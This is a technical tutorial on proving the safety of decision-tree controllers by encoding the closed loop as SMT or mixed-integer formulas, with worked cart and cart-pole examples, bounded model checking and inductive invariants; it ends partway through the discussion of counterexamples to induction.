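# Verifying the safety of decision-tree controllers with SMT solvers and inductive invariants

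## Decision-tree controllers, safety and SMT solvers

A decision-tree controller is a program that controls a system by comparing a few measured quantities with fixed thresholds to choose an action. Because the program consists only of nested threshold tests, a logical formula can represent it exactly. If the controlled system also follows simple enough rules, a single formula can describe both. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can then search for a solution to that formula in which the system reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision or a fallen pole. If the solver proves that no such solution exists, the system as modelled cannot reach that state.

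### States, actions and the closed loop

A *state* is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The standard small example is cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. Its state has four entries: the cart's position p and velocity v, the pole's angle θ from upright, and its angular velocity ω. An *action* is something the controller can do, in this case push the cart one way or the other. The *plant* is the system under control, written as a rule f that takes the current state and action and returns the next state. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state. Control engineers tend to say "controller" and machine-learning researchers "policy", but here they mean the same thing.

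Plugging the policy into the plant gives the *closed loop*:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

No free choice remains in this equation. If f is deterministic, the start state x₀ settles the whole run.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produces many of these policies by trial and error, usually models the plant as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function that maps each state and available action to a probability distribution over next states. The distribution depends only on the current state and action. Many versions also attach a number, called a reward, to each state, and training looks for a policy with a high expected total reward.

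SMT-based safety proofs mostly leave out transition probabilities. They model the next state either as a fixed function of the current state and action or as any member of a set of possible outcomes, such as all the positions a gust of wind could produce. A proof that something never happens under any possible outcome holds whatever the probabilities are.

### Trees and leaf regions

A *decision-tree policy* is a binary tree with a test at each inner node and an action at each leaf. To look up the action for a state, start at the root, go left if the test holds and right if it fails, and repeat until you reach a leaf. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, restrict the tests to the form xᵢ ≤ c, one state variable against one constant, and most tools produce trees of this kind. In their slides for the same work Schilling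 and colleagues show a tree that balances the pole, with a fresh decision every 0.02 seconds:

```
θ ≤ −0.014 ?
├─ yes:  −1
└─ no:   ω ≤ −0.201 ?
         ├─ yes:  −1
         └─ no:   +1
```

The actions −1 and +1 push the cart with equal force in opposite directions. Roughly, the tree pushes the cart in the direction the pole is falling.

The *leaf region* of a leaf is the set of states that reach it, defined by the test outcomes along the path from the root. For the leaf marked +1, the region is θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201. Leaf regions don't overlap, and together they cover the whole state space. A tree with n tests has n + 1 of them. When every test has the form xᵢ ≤ c, each region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. This tree doesn't test p or v, so its three boxes are unbounded in those two directions.

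The action is constant inside each box but can jump at the edge. With ω = 0, the tree pushes one way at θ = −0.0141 and the opposite way at θ = −0.0139. Schilling and colleagues point out that these jumps rule out the verification tools made for neural-network controllers, because those tools rely on similar states getting similar actions. A logical formula can handle the jumps by treating each leaf as a separate case.

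Behaviour trees, which roboticists use to order and switch between tasks, are a different structure despite the similar name.

### Where the trees come from

Trees are difficult to train directly with gradient descent, the method used for neural networks, which shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the result. A small shift in a tree's threshold usually has no effect, but when it moves a state across the threshold, the action changes abruptly. *SPOT* (2025) identifies this discontinuity as the reason straightforward gradient training fails on trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) nevertheless adapts gradient training to trees with single-variable tests, and optimises the tree policy directly, without a neural network as teacher.

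Search can also produce a tree without a teacher. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, restrict thresholds to a finite grid and search the possible trees, running candidates in a simulator. A tree of fixed shape with n tests, drawn from a list of P possible tests and A actions, has on the order of Pⁿ·Aⁿ⁺¹ variants, so the method is mostly designed to skip candidates. If moving a threshold from 1 to 2 would have left the outcome of every test in the last run unchanged, the new tree would produce the same run, and the search can skip it. The resulting tree is optimal for the chosen grid and start states, but not necessarily for other start states. One can also pose the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This requires an explicit model of the plant, and according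 to Kinská and colleagues, one such tool, OMDT, does not scale beyond trees of depth 3.

For a plant with finitely many states, existing tools can compute a table that lists a correct action for every state. A decision tree can then compress the table. The usual procedure is recursive. If all states in the table share an action, it creates a leaf. Otherwise, it picks the test that best separates the actions, splits the table in two, and repeats on each half. Schilling and colleagues note that any safety guarantee for the table also holds for the tree, because the tree reproduces the table exactly.

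Kinská and colleagues give up some of that exactness to get smaller trees. In their example, a robot on a hillside grid must reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, but 10% of the time it slides south instead of moving as told. An exact tree for the best controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that do not matter, such as those in places the robot never visits, reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the probability of success to drop by at most 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree is much easier to read, but it takes a route on which repeated slides can carry the robot into an obstacle, so anyone who needs a guarantee that the robot never hits one has to verify the small tree itself.

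The third source, which is behind much of the work on SMT proofs, is *distillation*, in which a neural network is trained first and a tree is then fitted to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the VIPER algorithm for this purpose. VIPER first runs the network in the simulator and records each state visited and the network's action there. It then resamples these records so that states where a mistake would lose more reward appear more often. A state's weight is the expected total reward if the network continues from there, minus the expected total if the worst available action is taken first. An ordinary tree-fitting program then fits a tree to the resampled data. In the next round VIPER runs this tree instead of the network, because an imperfect imitation can reach states that the network never visited. It labels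 the new states with the network's actions, adds them to the records and fits another tree. After a set number of rounds (80 in the largest experiment), it returns the tree that performed best.

The weighting has a large effect on tree size. On the Atari game Pong, with positions and velocities as the state instead of raw pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21. DAgger, the older imitation algorithm that VIPER modifies, weights all mistakes equally and needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER uses its nodes for the critical states. In most Pong positions a wrong move matters little, so a tree that copies the network faithfully in all of them mostly stores detail that never affects the score. Harder control problems still need large trees. For half-cheetah,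 a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below the network.

A decision tree trained to imitate a safe neural network may still be unsafe, and a safety proof for the tree does not guarantee that the network is safe. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of five to seven cooperating drones into trees with about 1,800 inner nodes each, which chose the network's action in 97.9% of held-out cases. They analysed the trees with a probabilistic model checker, a tool that computes the probability of an event in a finite random system, and then simulated the original networks to check whether the results held for them too. The safety figures agreed to within 0.6 percentage points, which is encouraging but does not prove the networks safe. It is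 simpler to deploy the tree itself, so that the proof applies directly to the running controller.

### Safety, and why simulation cannot settle it

Let X₀ be the set of allowed start states and B the set of bad states. The closed loop is *safe* if no run that starts in X₀ enters B at any step. A controller that does nothing may well be safe in this sense, so people often also want the system to reach a goal. A *reach-avoid* property requires every run to reach a goal set G without entering B on the way. Kinská and colleagues' definition does not restrict what happens after a run reaches G. Schilling and colleagues add a deadline and assume for convenience that a run stays in G once it gets there.

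Both definitions refer to every run, but simulation can't check every run. Each simulation tests one start state, and the allowed start states of a cart-pole fill a region of four-dimensional space, so any finite number of simulations leaves almost all of them untested. Testing a grid of points doesn't solve this, because a tree can output a different action somewhere between two neighbouring grid points.

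Repeated simulation provides statistical evidence of safety. If 50 runs from independently drawn start states all finish without a failure, we can exclude failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence. In general, n such runs exclude rates above roughly 3/n. This bound shrinks with more testing but never reaches zero. It also depends on how the start states are drawn, and the controller may face a different distribution in use. Simulation can therefore miss real failures. For example, Bastani and colleagues had a 31-node tree that played a toy version of Pong perfectly in simulation, but a solver then found a start state from which the paddle misses the ball.

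More sophisticated testing methods deliberately search for failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide these methods by whether they aim to find any disturbance that makes the system fail, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. All of them treat the controller as a black box, so they can handle controllers far too large to analyse from the inside. The Stanford AI Lab describes this as trading formal guarantees for scalability. There is less need for that trade with a decision tree, because its internal logic is a list of inequalities.

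### What an SMT solver does

An SMT solver takes a formula made of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". In the linear arithmetic used here, each comparison is between a weighted sum of variables and a constant, as in x + 2y ≥ 6. The solver answers *satisfiable* if some values of the variables make the formula true, and it returns such values. It answers *unsatisfiable* if no values do.

To prove a claim about all states, we give the solver the claim's negation. For safety, this is a formula describing a run that starts in X₀, follows the closed-loop dynamics and enters B. We look for an unsafe run because finding a safe one would show nothing about the others. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns values that describe a concrete failing run, which an engineer can replay and study. If it is unsatisfiable, no such run exists, which proves the claim. The proof applies to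 a physical machine only as far as the formula describes the plant correctly.

The cart-pole tree is small enough to follow a solver by hand. Take the claim that the tree returns +1 whenever θ ≥ 0. The tree returns −1 exactly when θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201, so the opposite of the claim is

θ ≥ 0 and (θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201).

The introductory article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes how a solver divides the work between two components. The first, a Boolean search, ignores the arithmetic and treats the comparisons as switches A, B and C, in order of appearance. It looks for a setting that makes "A and (B or C)" true, and may try A and B on, C off. The second component checks whether actual numbers can produce that setting. None can, because θ would have to be at least 0 and at most −0.014. The solver therefore adds the rule "not both A and B" and resumes the search. The next setting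 has A and C on, B off, and some numbers do produce it, for instance θ = 0 and ω = −0.3. The solver returns "satisfiable", which means the claim is false. When the pole stands upright but is rotating quickly in the negative direction, the tree pushes −1.

A weaker claim covers only states with θ ≥ 0 and ω ≥ 0. Its formula has a fourth comparison, ω ≥ 0, which contradicts ω ≤ −0.201, just as θ ≥ 0 contradicts θ ≤ −0.014. Once the solver has added a rule for each contradiction, no assignment of true and false to the comparisons satisfies the formula and the rules, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". These two contradictions are enough to prove the claim for all of the infinitely many states it covers. The process of adding rules always ends, because finitely many comparisons allow only finitely many such rules.

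In a real problem the comparisons involve sums of several variables, and spotting a clash takes more than a glance. Dutertre and de Moura (2006), in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, adapted the simplex method, a classic algorithm from linear optimisation, to this job. Their procedure first gives each sum a name, such as s = x + y, so that every comparison becomes an upper or lower bound on a single variable. The equations then stay the same throughout the search and only the bounds change. Checking a setting of the switches means finding a vector x with

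Ax = 0 and lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j,

where the matrix A holds the equations and lⱼ and uⱼ are the current bounds. When the Boolean search backs out of a choice, the procedure only has to restore the old bounds. When the bounds clash, it returns a smallest clashing group, meaning one that would stop clashing if any member were gone. A smaller group makes a stronger rule, which removes more settings at once, and Dutertre and de Moura saw dramatic speed-ups in solvers that report minimal groups over a predecessor that did not. The procedure computes with exact fractions, so rounding error cannot slip into a proof. A tree's own tests, xᵢ ≤ c, are bounds on single variables from the start; the equations come from the plant.

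*Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (2013) lists this procedure as the core of linear reasoning in nearly every leading solver, including Z3, which Bastani and colleagues used. The Boolean part of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every formula, but solvers do well on many that arise in practice. In *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025), the August 2025 results from the annual solver competition SMT-COMP, the best entrant found satisfying values for 483 of 497 problems in linear real arithmetic, with a limit of 20 minutes each. That track scores only "satisfiable" answers, so it measures how well solvers find violations, not how quickly they can prove that none exist.

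## Writing one control step as a formula

To search for an unsafe run, a solver needs the closed loop written as a formula. This is usually a *transition relation* T(s, s′), which is true when the system can move from state s to state s′ in one step. The prime marks a value after the step, so if p is the current position, p′ is the position one step later. *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (2022) uses this notation for computer programs and writes T as a linear formula over the variables and their primed copies. A piecewise linear plant with a decision-tree controller can be written the same way. Longer runs are encoded with one copy of T per step.

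### The cart

A cart on a straight track has position p and velocity v. In each step it moves by its current velocity, so p′ = p + v, and a tree with one test sets its next velocity:

```
p ≤ 5 ?
├─ yes:  v′ = 1
└─ no:   v′ = 0
```

The cart starts at rest (v = 0) at a position p with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. The action a is the commanded velocity, and the plant follows the rules p′ = p + v and v′ = a.

A cart starting at p = 0.5 stays there for one step because v is still 0, then moves to 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. At 5.5 the tree commands a stop, but the cart still moves by its old velocity in that step, so it comes to rest at 6.5. A cart starting at p = 0 reaches exactly 5, where the test still holds, so it gets one more push and comes to rest at 7.

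### From paths to modes

To build T, start with the inequalities that define one leaf region: each test on the path from the root, or its negation where the path goes right. Then put the leaf's action into the plant rule in place of a. For the cart's left leaf, v′ = a becomes v′ = 1, and the whole mode reads

p ≤ 5 ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 1,

where ∧ means "and". Doing the same for the other leaf and joining the two modes with ∨, meaning "or", gives the complete formula:

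T(s, s′) = (p ≤ 5 ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 1) ∨ (p > 5 ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 0).

The cart-pole tree from the previous section works the same way. For the plant, Bastani and colleagues use the linear approximation s′ = As + Ba, which is good as long as the pole stays close to upright. Here A and B hold fixed coefficients. The tree has two leaves with action −1, and both give the rule s′ = As − B, so they can share a mode:

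((θ ≤ −0.014 ∨ ω ≤ −0.201) ∧ s′ = As − B) ∨ (θ > −0.014 ∧ ω > −0.201 ∧ s′ = As + B).

Substituting the action first can also remove nonlinear terms from the plant rule. The product a·v is not linear in a and v together, but once a is the constant 1 or −1, it becomes v or −v. So when the leaves hold constant actions, the plant can depend on the action in any way, provided that it is piecewise linear in the state for each action.

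### Three ways to join the cases

The cart's formula is a disjunction of conjunctions. It treats the tree as a list of regions with one output each, and *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) defines a decision tree the same way. The same step can also be written as a conjunction of implications (if p ≤ 5 then the first rule applies, *and* if p > 5 then the second one does) or as a nested if-then-else that follows the tree from the root down. In the table, Rᵢ is the region of mode i, s′ = Aᵢs + bᵢ is its linear rule, ⋁ and ⋀ join all modes with "or" and "and", ⇒ means "implies", and ¬ means "not".

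| Form | Shape | If no region contains s | If two regions contain s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction of conjunctions | ⋁ᵢ (s ∈ Rᵢ ∧ s′ = Aᵢs + bᵢ) | s has no successor | Either rule may apply |
| Conjunction of implications | ⋀ᵢ (s ∈ Rᵢ ⇒ s′ = Aᵢs + bᵢ) | s′ can be anything | Both rules must hold at once |
| Nested if-then-else | (test ∧ left subtree) ∨ (¬test ∧ right subtree) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

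A tree sends every state to exactly one leaf, so the three forms agree for a correctly written tree. They differ when someone makes a mistake with the regions. Suppose the cart's tests became p < 5 and p > 5, leaving out p = 5. In the disjunction, a cart at exactly 5 would have no successor, so the search would drop every run that reaches 5. The only runs that reach 7 start from p = 0 and p = 1, and both land on 5 first, so the solver would wrongly report that the cart never reaches 7. In the conjunction of implications, the same mistake would let the cart jump anywhere from p = 5. This produces false alarms, but an engineer who replays the reported run will notice the impossible jump.

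The forms also differ in length. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes the disjunction of paths as the straightforward encoding but uses the nested form because it is more compact. A balanced tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 leaves. Its paths contain 128 × 7 = 896 comparisons, while the nested form contains each test twice, once plain and once negated, or 254 in total. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses a nested encoding for the reverse task, in which the solver looks for a tree that meets the requirements.

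The conjunction of implications suits the solver's Boolean search, because "A implies B" is the same as "not A, or B". Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, write trees this way. One of their examples returns action 1 if x ≤ 0.001 and action 3 otherwise, which becomes

(u = 3 ∨ x ≤ 0.001) ∧ (u = 1 ∨ x > 0.001),

with u for the action. They derived this tree from a neural network with a single hidden neuron, and the two compute exactly the same function. The network's formula needs an extra variable z for the neuron's output, plus the constraints z ≥ x, z ≥ 0 and (z = 0 ∨ z = x) to make z the larger of x and 0. A bigger network adds such a variable for every hidden neuron, whereas the tree's tests refer directly to the state. On networks that Chang and colleagues converted into equivalent trees, verification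 ran up to 21 times faster for mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole.

### A misprinted transition constraint

The 2018 VIPER paper mixes up two of these forms. For each step, Bastani and colleagues print the constraint

⋁ᵢ (s ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ s′ = βᵢ·s),

where the regions Sᵢ divide up the state space and βᵢ holds the coefficients of the linear rule in Sᵢ. This is a disjunction of implications. An implication with a false premise counts as true, and a state lies in only one region. So as soon as there are two or more regions, at least one premise is false, its implication is true, and one true member makes the whole disjunction true. The printed constraint holds for every pair of states and excludes nothing.

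For the cart it would read

(p ≤ 5 ⇒ (p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 1)) ∨ (p > 5 ⇒ (p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 0)).

For a cart at rest at p = 0, the formula accepts p′ = 100, v′ = −7 as the next state. The first implication is false, because 0 ≤ 5 holds but its conclusion does not. The second is true, because 0 > 5 is false, and the ∨ requires only one of them to be true. Changing the ∨ to ∧ fixes the formula, and so does changing each ⇒ to ∧ instead.

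With the constraint as printed, the solver could chain together arbitrary states and would find a "counterexample" for every controller. Yet Bastani and colleagues report that Z3 found none for their toy Pong controller after they either added a test to the tree or lengthened the paddle, and that it proved their cart-pole controller safe for ten steps. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) reuses VIPER's tree encoding for cart-pole and also reports unsatisfiable results. The VIPER code must therefore have used a different constraint, although this is inferred from the results because the paper does not mention the discrepancy. The results do not show that the code's constraint was right, since a constraint that excludes too much also gives "unsatisfiable". The missed ball that Z3 found before the repairs is some reassurance, because the paddle's oscillation near the edge of the screen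 looks like a real run of the game.

Excluding too much is the more dangerous error. Joining the modes as ⋀ᵢ (s ∈ Rᵢ ∧ s′ = Aᵢs + bᵢ) would require the state to lie in every region at once. No state does, so every controller would be reported safe. Two quick queries catch both kinds of mistake by checking that T holds for a step copied from the simulator, such as (p, v) = (0, 0) to (0, 1), and fails for an impossible one, such as (0, 0) to (100, −7).

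### Counting modes

A tree with L leaves and a plant with K pieces can have up to L × K modes. The cart has 2 × 1 = 2 modes. If we put a wall at position 6, then p′ = p + v when p + v ≤ 6 and p′ = 6 otherwise. The plant now has two pieces, and the closed loop has up to four modes. The boundary p + v = 6 runs diagonally through the state space, so the modes are no longer boxes, even though the leaf regions still are.

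Some combinations contain no states. With the wall in place, one of the four modes requires both p ≤ 5 and p + v > 6, and hence v > 1. If the model limits v to between 0 and 1, no state satisfies this and the mode can be removed. Devos and colleagues automate this pruning by dropping any branch whose conditions are incompatible with the other constraints. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) start from trees of depth 7 and apply a simpler clean-up that removes branches whose thresholds lie outside the state space and merges leaves with the same action, without changing what the policy does.

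Chang and colleagues avoid writing out the product by keeping the action as a variable and stating the policy and the plant separately, as u = π(s) ∧ s′ = h(s, u), where h is the plant rule. With 128 leaves and 10 plant pieces, this takes 138 cases instead of as many as 1,280. The formula is much shorter, but the solver may still have to work through the combinations during its search, and their number multiplies over several steps.

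### The version with 0/1 variables

Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs take a list of linear inequalities that must all hold at once. They have no "or", so the encoding has to imitate one with variables that can only be 0 or 1. *Sampling-based Polytopic Trees for Approximate Optimal Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2018) gives the standard version for piecewise linear plants. Each mode i gets a variable δᵢ, and the δᵢ add up to 1, which selects exactly one mode. The linear rule of mode i then becomes

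−M(1 − δᵢ) ≤ s′ − Aᵢs − bᵢ ≤ M(1 − δᵢ),

where M is a large constant. If δᵢ = 1, both outer terms are 0 and the rule holds exactly. If δᵢ = 0, the inequalities only keep the difference between −M and M, which is no restriction when M is large enough. An inequality g(s) ≤ 0 that bounds the region turns into g(s) ≤ M(1 − δᵢ) in the same way.

The cart needs only one such variable, because 1 − δ can stand for the other mode. With positions limited to 0 ≤ p ≤ 10, the step is

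p′ = p + v,  v′ = δ,  p ≤ 5 + M(1 − δ),  p ≥ 5 − Mδ.

The right value here is M = 5. *Learning Mixed-Integer Convex Optimization Strategies for Robot Planning and Control* (2020) defines M as an upper bound on the constrained expression, and p − 5 and 5 − p are both at most 5 in this range. With M = 1, δ = 1 would require 4 ≤ p ≤ 5 and δ = 0 would require 5 ≤ p ≤ 6. The solver would then declare the cart safe only because no start state between 0 and 1 would have a successor.

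If M is far too large, the formula is still correct but harder to solve. These solvers usually begin by allowing fractions for δ, then split into the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1. At δ = 0.5, M = 5 still confines p to between 2.5 and 7.5, but M = 1000 doesn't confine it, so the solver can't rule anything out before it splits. Rounding can also loosen a test. If M is a million and the solver accepts δ = 0.999999 as 1, the test p ≤ 5 becomes p ≤ 6.

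Unlike the SMT version, a mixed-integer program cannot use strict inequalities, so p > 5 becomes p ≥ 5 and the formula allows both actions when p is exactly 5. This can cause a false alarm but not a false proof, because the formula still includes the cart's real behaviour. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) applies the same 0/1 technique to systems that switch between several linear rules, to find states that violate a proposed safety certificate.

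### Uncertain outcomes

So far each state has had one successor, but a transition relation doesn't require this, as *OVERT* (2021) notes in its definition. Suppose the cart's motor sometimes misses a command and keeps its old velocity. The left-hand mode becomes

p ≤ 5 ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ (v′ = 1 ∨ v′ = v),

and the right-hand one changes in the same way. For wind that shifts the cart by up to 0.1 per step, a new variable w with −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1 enters the position rule, p′ = p + v + w. Since w appears only there, we can also leave it out and write p + v − 0.1 ≤ p′ ≤ p + v + 0.1. If the same gust also changed the velocity, w would have to stay. Separate intervals for p′ and v′ would allow the wind to push the position forwards and the velocity backwards in a single step, which is an over-approximation.

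The solver can choose the start state, w and the motor's response, so an "unsatisfiable" result covers every gust and every missed command in the model.

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues build their plants from rules of this kind. Each rule has an action label, a condition on the current state, and an update that sets each variable either to a linear expression or to any value in a fixed interval. Rules with the same label can have overlapping conditions, and where they overlap, any of those rules may fire.

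### Linear leaves and slanted tests

A leaf can also hold a linear function of the state instead of a fixed action. In one cart-pole experiment, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with a single test and a linear function at each of its two leaves. If a leaf returns a = k·s, where k lists one coefficient per state variable, then s′ = As + Ba becomes s′ = (A + Bkᵀ)s, which is still linear. If the motor limits the force to between −a_max and a_max, each such leaf splits into as many as three modes, one for each limit and one for the range between them. If the plant contains the product a·v, a constant action keeps that term linear, but a linear leaf turns it into a product of state variables, which linear arithmetic cannot express.

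Tests on weighted sums, such as p + 2v ≤ 5, need no change to the encoding because linear arithmetic already allows them. Such tests can make trees much smaller. Vasic and colleagues use a grid world in which the best policy goes left below the diagonal and right above it. A tree with single-variable tests must approximate the diagonal with a staircase, which takes 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. A single weighted-sum test can represent the diagonal at either size.

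Their MoËT policies combine several ordinary trees with a gate that picks which tree to use. The gate gives tree i the weight exp(θᵢ·s) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·s), where θᵢ is a list of learned coefficients, and the version they verify uses only the tree with the largest weight. A linear solver can't handle the exponentials, but they aren't needed to find the largest weight. All the weights have the same denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so tree i has the largest weight exactly when θᵢ·s ≥ θⱼ·s for every other j. Chang and colleagues' trees pass a weighted sum through the logistic function and compare the result with 0.5, which is the same as comparing the sum with 0.

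### Thresholds and rounding

The solver's arithmetic is exact, but the deployed controller almost always uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The difference is tiny and has no effect for most states, but near a threshold it can send the state to a different leaf.

Suppose the cart starts at p = 10⁻¹⁷, well inside the allowed range. In exact arithmetic it later reaches 5 + 10⁻¹⁷, so the tree commands a stop and the cart comes to rest just past 6. A program that tracks the position in 64-bit floating point computes 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, and later computes the position as exactly 5. The test p ≤ 5 then holds, so the tree commands another push and the cart ends at 7. A rounding error in the seventeenth decimal place has moved the stopping point by almost a full unit. A proof for all start states would still cover this outcome, because the exact run from p = 0 also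 ends at 7, but such coverage is not guaranteed in general.

One remedy is to widen both tests. If the number that the controller compares with 5 is always within ε of the true position, then the formula

(p ≤ 5 + ε ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 1) ∨ (p > 5 − ε ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ v′ = 0)

includes every step the real controller can take. This works only with the disjunction. The implications would demand v′ = 1 and v′ = 0 together in the overlap, and every run that entered it would vanish. The same ε can absorb sensor error, which is usually far larger than rounding error. The thresholds themselves also need care when someone copies them into the formula. The number that a 64-bit program stores for 0.1 is slightly larger than 1/10, and a printed tree may show thresholds rounded to only a few digits.

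How much ε matters depends on how close the states come to a threshold. For their 769-node Atari Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues computed how far each of five random states could shift, in all variables at once, before the tree's action changed. The margins were between 0.5 and 2.8, much larger than any rounding error. But five states are little evidence about a long run, which may eventually pass close to a threshold.

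König and colleagues observed this effect. Their verifier propagates sets of states forwards instead of solving a formula, and it uses 32-bit floating point. They verified cart-pole policies in two layouts, pruned and unpruned, which choose the same action in every state. On average, they could prove 63.5 steps safe for the pruned trees and 64.1 for the unpruned ones, and they attribute the difference to rounding errors near the thresholds. Their proofs are valid for both layouts because the verifier rounds every bound outwards, so the computed set always contains the exact set.

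## From a fixed number of steps to a proof for all time

The formula T covers one step. To search for a failure within n steps, we chain n copies of T together, so that each step starts where the last one ended, and ask for a run that begins in a start state and contains a bad one:

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ Bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₙ)).

This is a *bounded check*, and n is its *horizon*. Most papers call the technique bounded model checking, and Stanford course slides credit it to Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu in 1999. If the formula is satisfiable, the values of s₀ to sₙ give a complete failing run. If it is unsatisfiable, no run fails within n steps, but one may fail at step n + 1.

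### Six safe steps and a failure at the seventh

The cart from the previous section starts at rest with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, and its tree commands velocity 1 while p ≤ 5 and velocity 0 otherwise. Suppose the safety condition is p ≤ 6. With a horizon of 6, the check is unsatisfiable because the cart stands still for one step and then advances by 1 per step. After six steps it has moved at most 5 units, so p is at most 6.

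With a horizon of 7, the check is satisfiable, and the solver might return this run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stop command at step 6 comes one step too late, so every cart that starts with p above 0 fails at step 7. A cart that starts at exactly 0 is at 6 after seven steps and fails at step 8.

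The ten-step cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues is a bounded check of this kind. They want the pole to stay near upright forever, from any start with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, as in the cart-pole model described earlier, the proof covers only 0.2 seconds.

Tools usually raise the horizon one step at a time. Brain, Joshi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction (extended version)* that at each new step, a tool can then assume all earlier states are safe and check only whether the last state is bad. The first failing run found this way is a shortest one, which makes it easier to study.

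A system with finitely many states has a horizon long enough to settle whether it is safe for all time, because a run that visits no state twice must end eventually. De Moura, Rueß and Sorea (2003) note in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* that such a horizon usually takes too much computation to find, and that many systems with infinitely many states have none. The cart is an easy case because every run comes to rest by step 8 and repeats the same state from then on, so checking eight steps and proving that s₉ always equals s₈ covers all time. A cart-pole system does not settle like this if its controller always pushes one way or the other.

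### Three conditions

Induction removes the horizon. Choose a set of states, written as a formula Inv, and give the solver three queries:

| What must hold | Query that must be unsatisfiable |
|---|---|
| Every start state is in the set | Init(s) ∧ ¬Inv(s) |
| No step leads out of the set | Inv(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ∧ ¬Inv(s′) |
| No bad state is in the set | Inv(s) ∧ Bad(s) |

A set that meets all three conditions is an *inductive invariant*, and its existence proves the system safe for all time. In any run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the state s₀ is in the set by the first condition. If sₜ is in the set, then sₜ₊₁ is too, by the second condition. So every state of the run is in the set, and by the third condition none of them is bad.

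Each query contains at most one copy of T, however long the system runs. The hard part is now choosing the set. For example, the set of all states passes the first two queries but contains the bad states, while the empty set passes the last two but leaves out the start states.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems*, use the same three conditions for a piecewise linear plant whose controller is a lookup table with one fixed input per cell, much like a tree with one action per leaf. Their solver searches for the table and the invariant together. An invariant shows only that the system avoids the bad states, so to show that it also reaches its goal, they give each cell a whole number, which is 0 exactly on the goal cells. The number must never rise along a run, and outside the goal it must fall within every k steps. A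 run that starts in a cell numbered V therefore reaches the goal in at most k·V steps.

The second condition covers a full step of the closed loop, not only the controller's decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods for neural-network policies, and most of those it lists are "step-wise". A step-wise method checks whether the policy can choose a forbidden action somewhere in a given set of inputs, without modelling what the action does to the plant. Even if a policy passed this test for every input, the cart might not stop in time, because its failure comes from the delay between the command and the motion.

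### Strengthening the cart's safety condition

Now let the safety condition be p ≤ 7, which the cart does satisfy. The obvious candidate for the invariant is the safe set itself. It contains the start states and no bad ones, but the second query is satisfiable. The solver may return p = 7, v = 5, a state inside the set that leads to p = 12.

The cart never travels at velocity 5, because it starts at rest and the tree commands only 0 or 1. But the query assumes only that p ≤ 7 in the first state, so the solver can pick any velocity. A state like this, which is inside the candidate but has a successor outside it, is a *counterexample to induction*.

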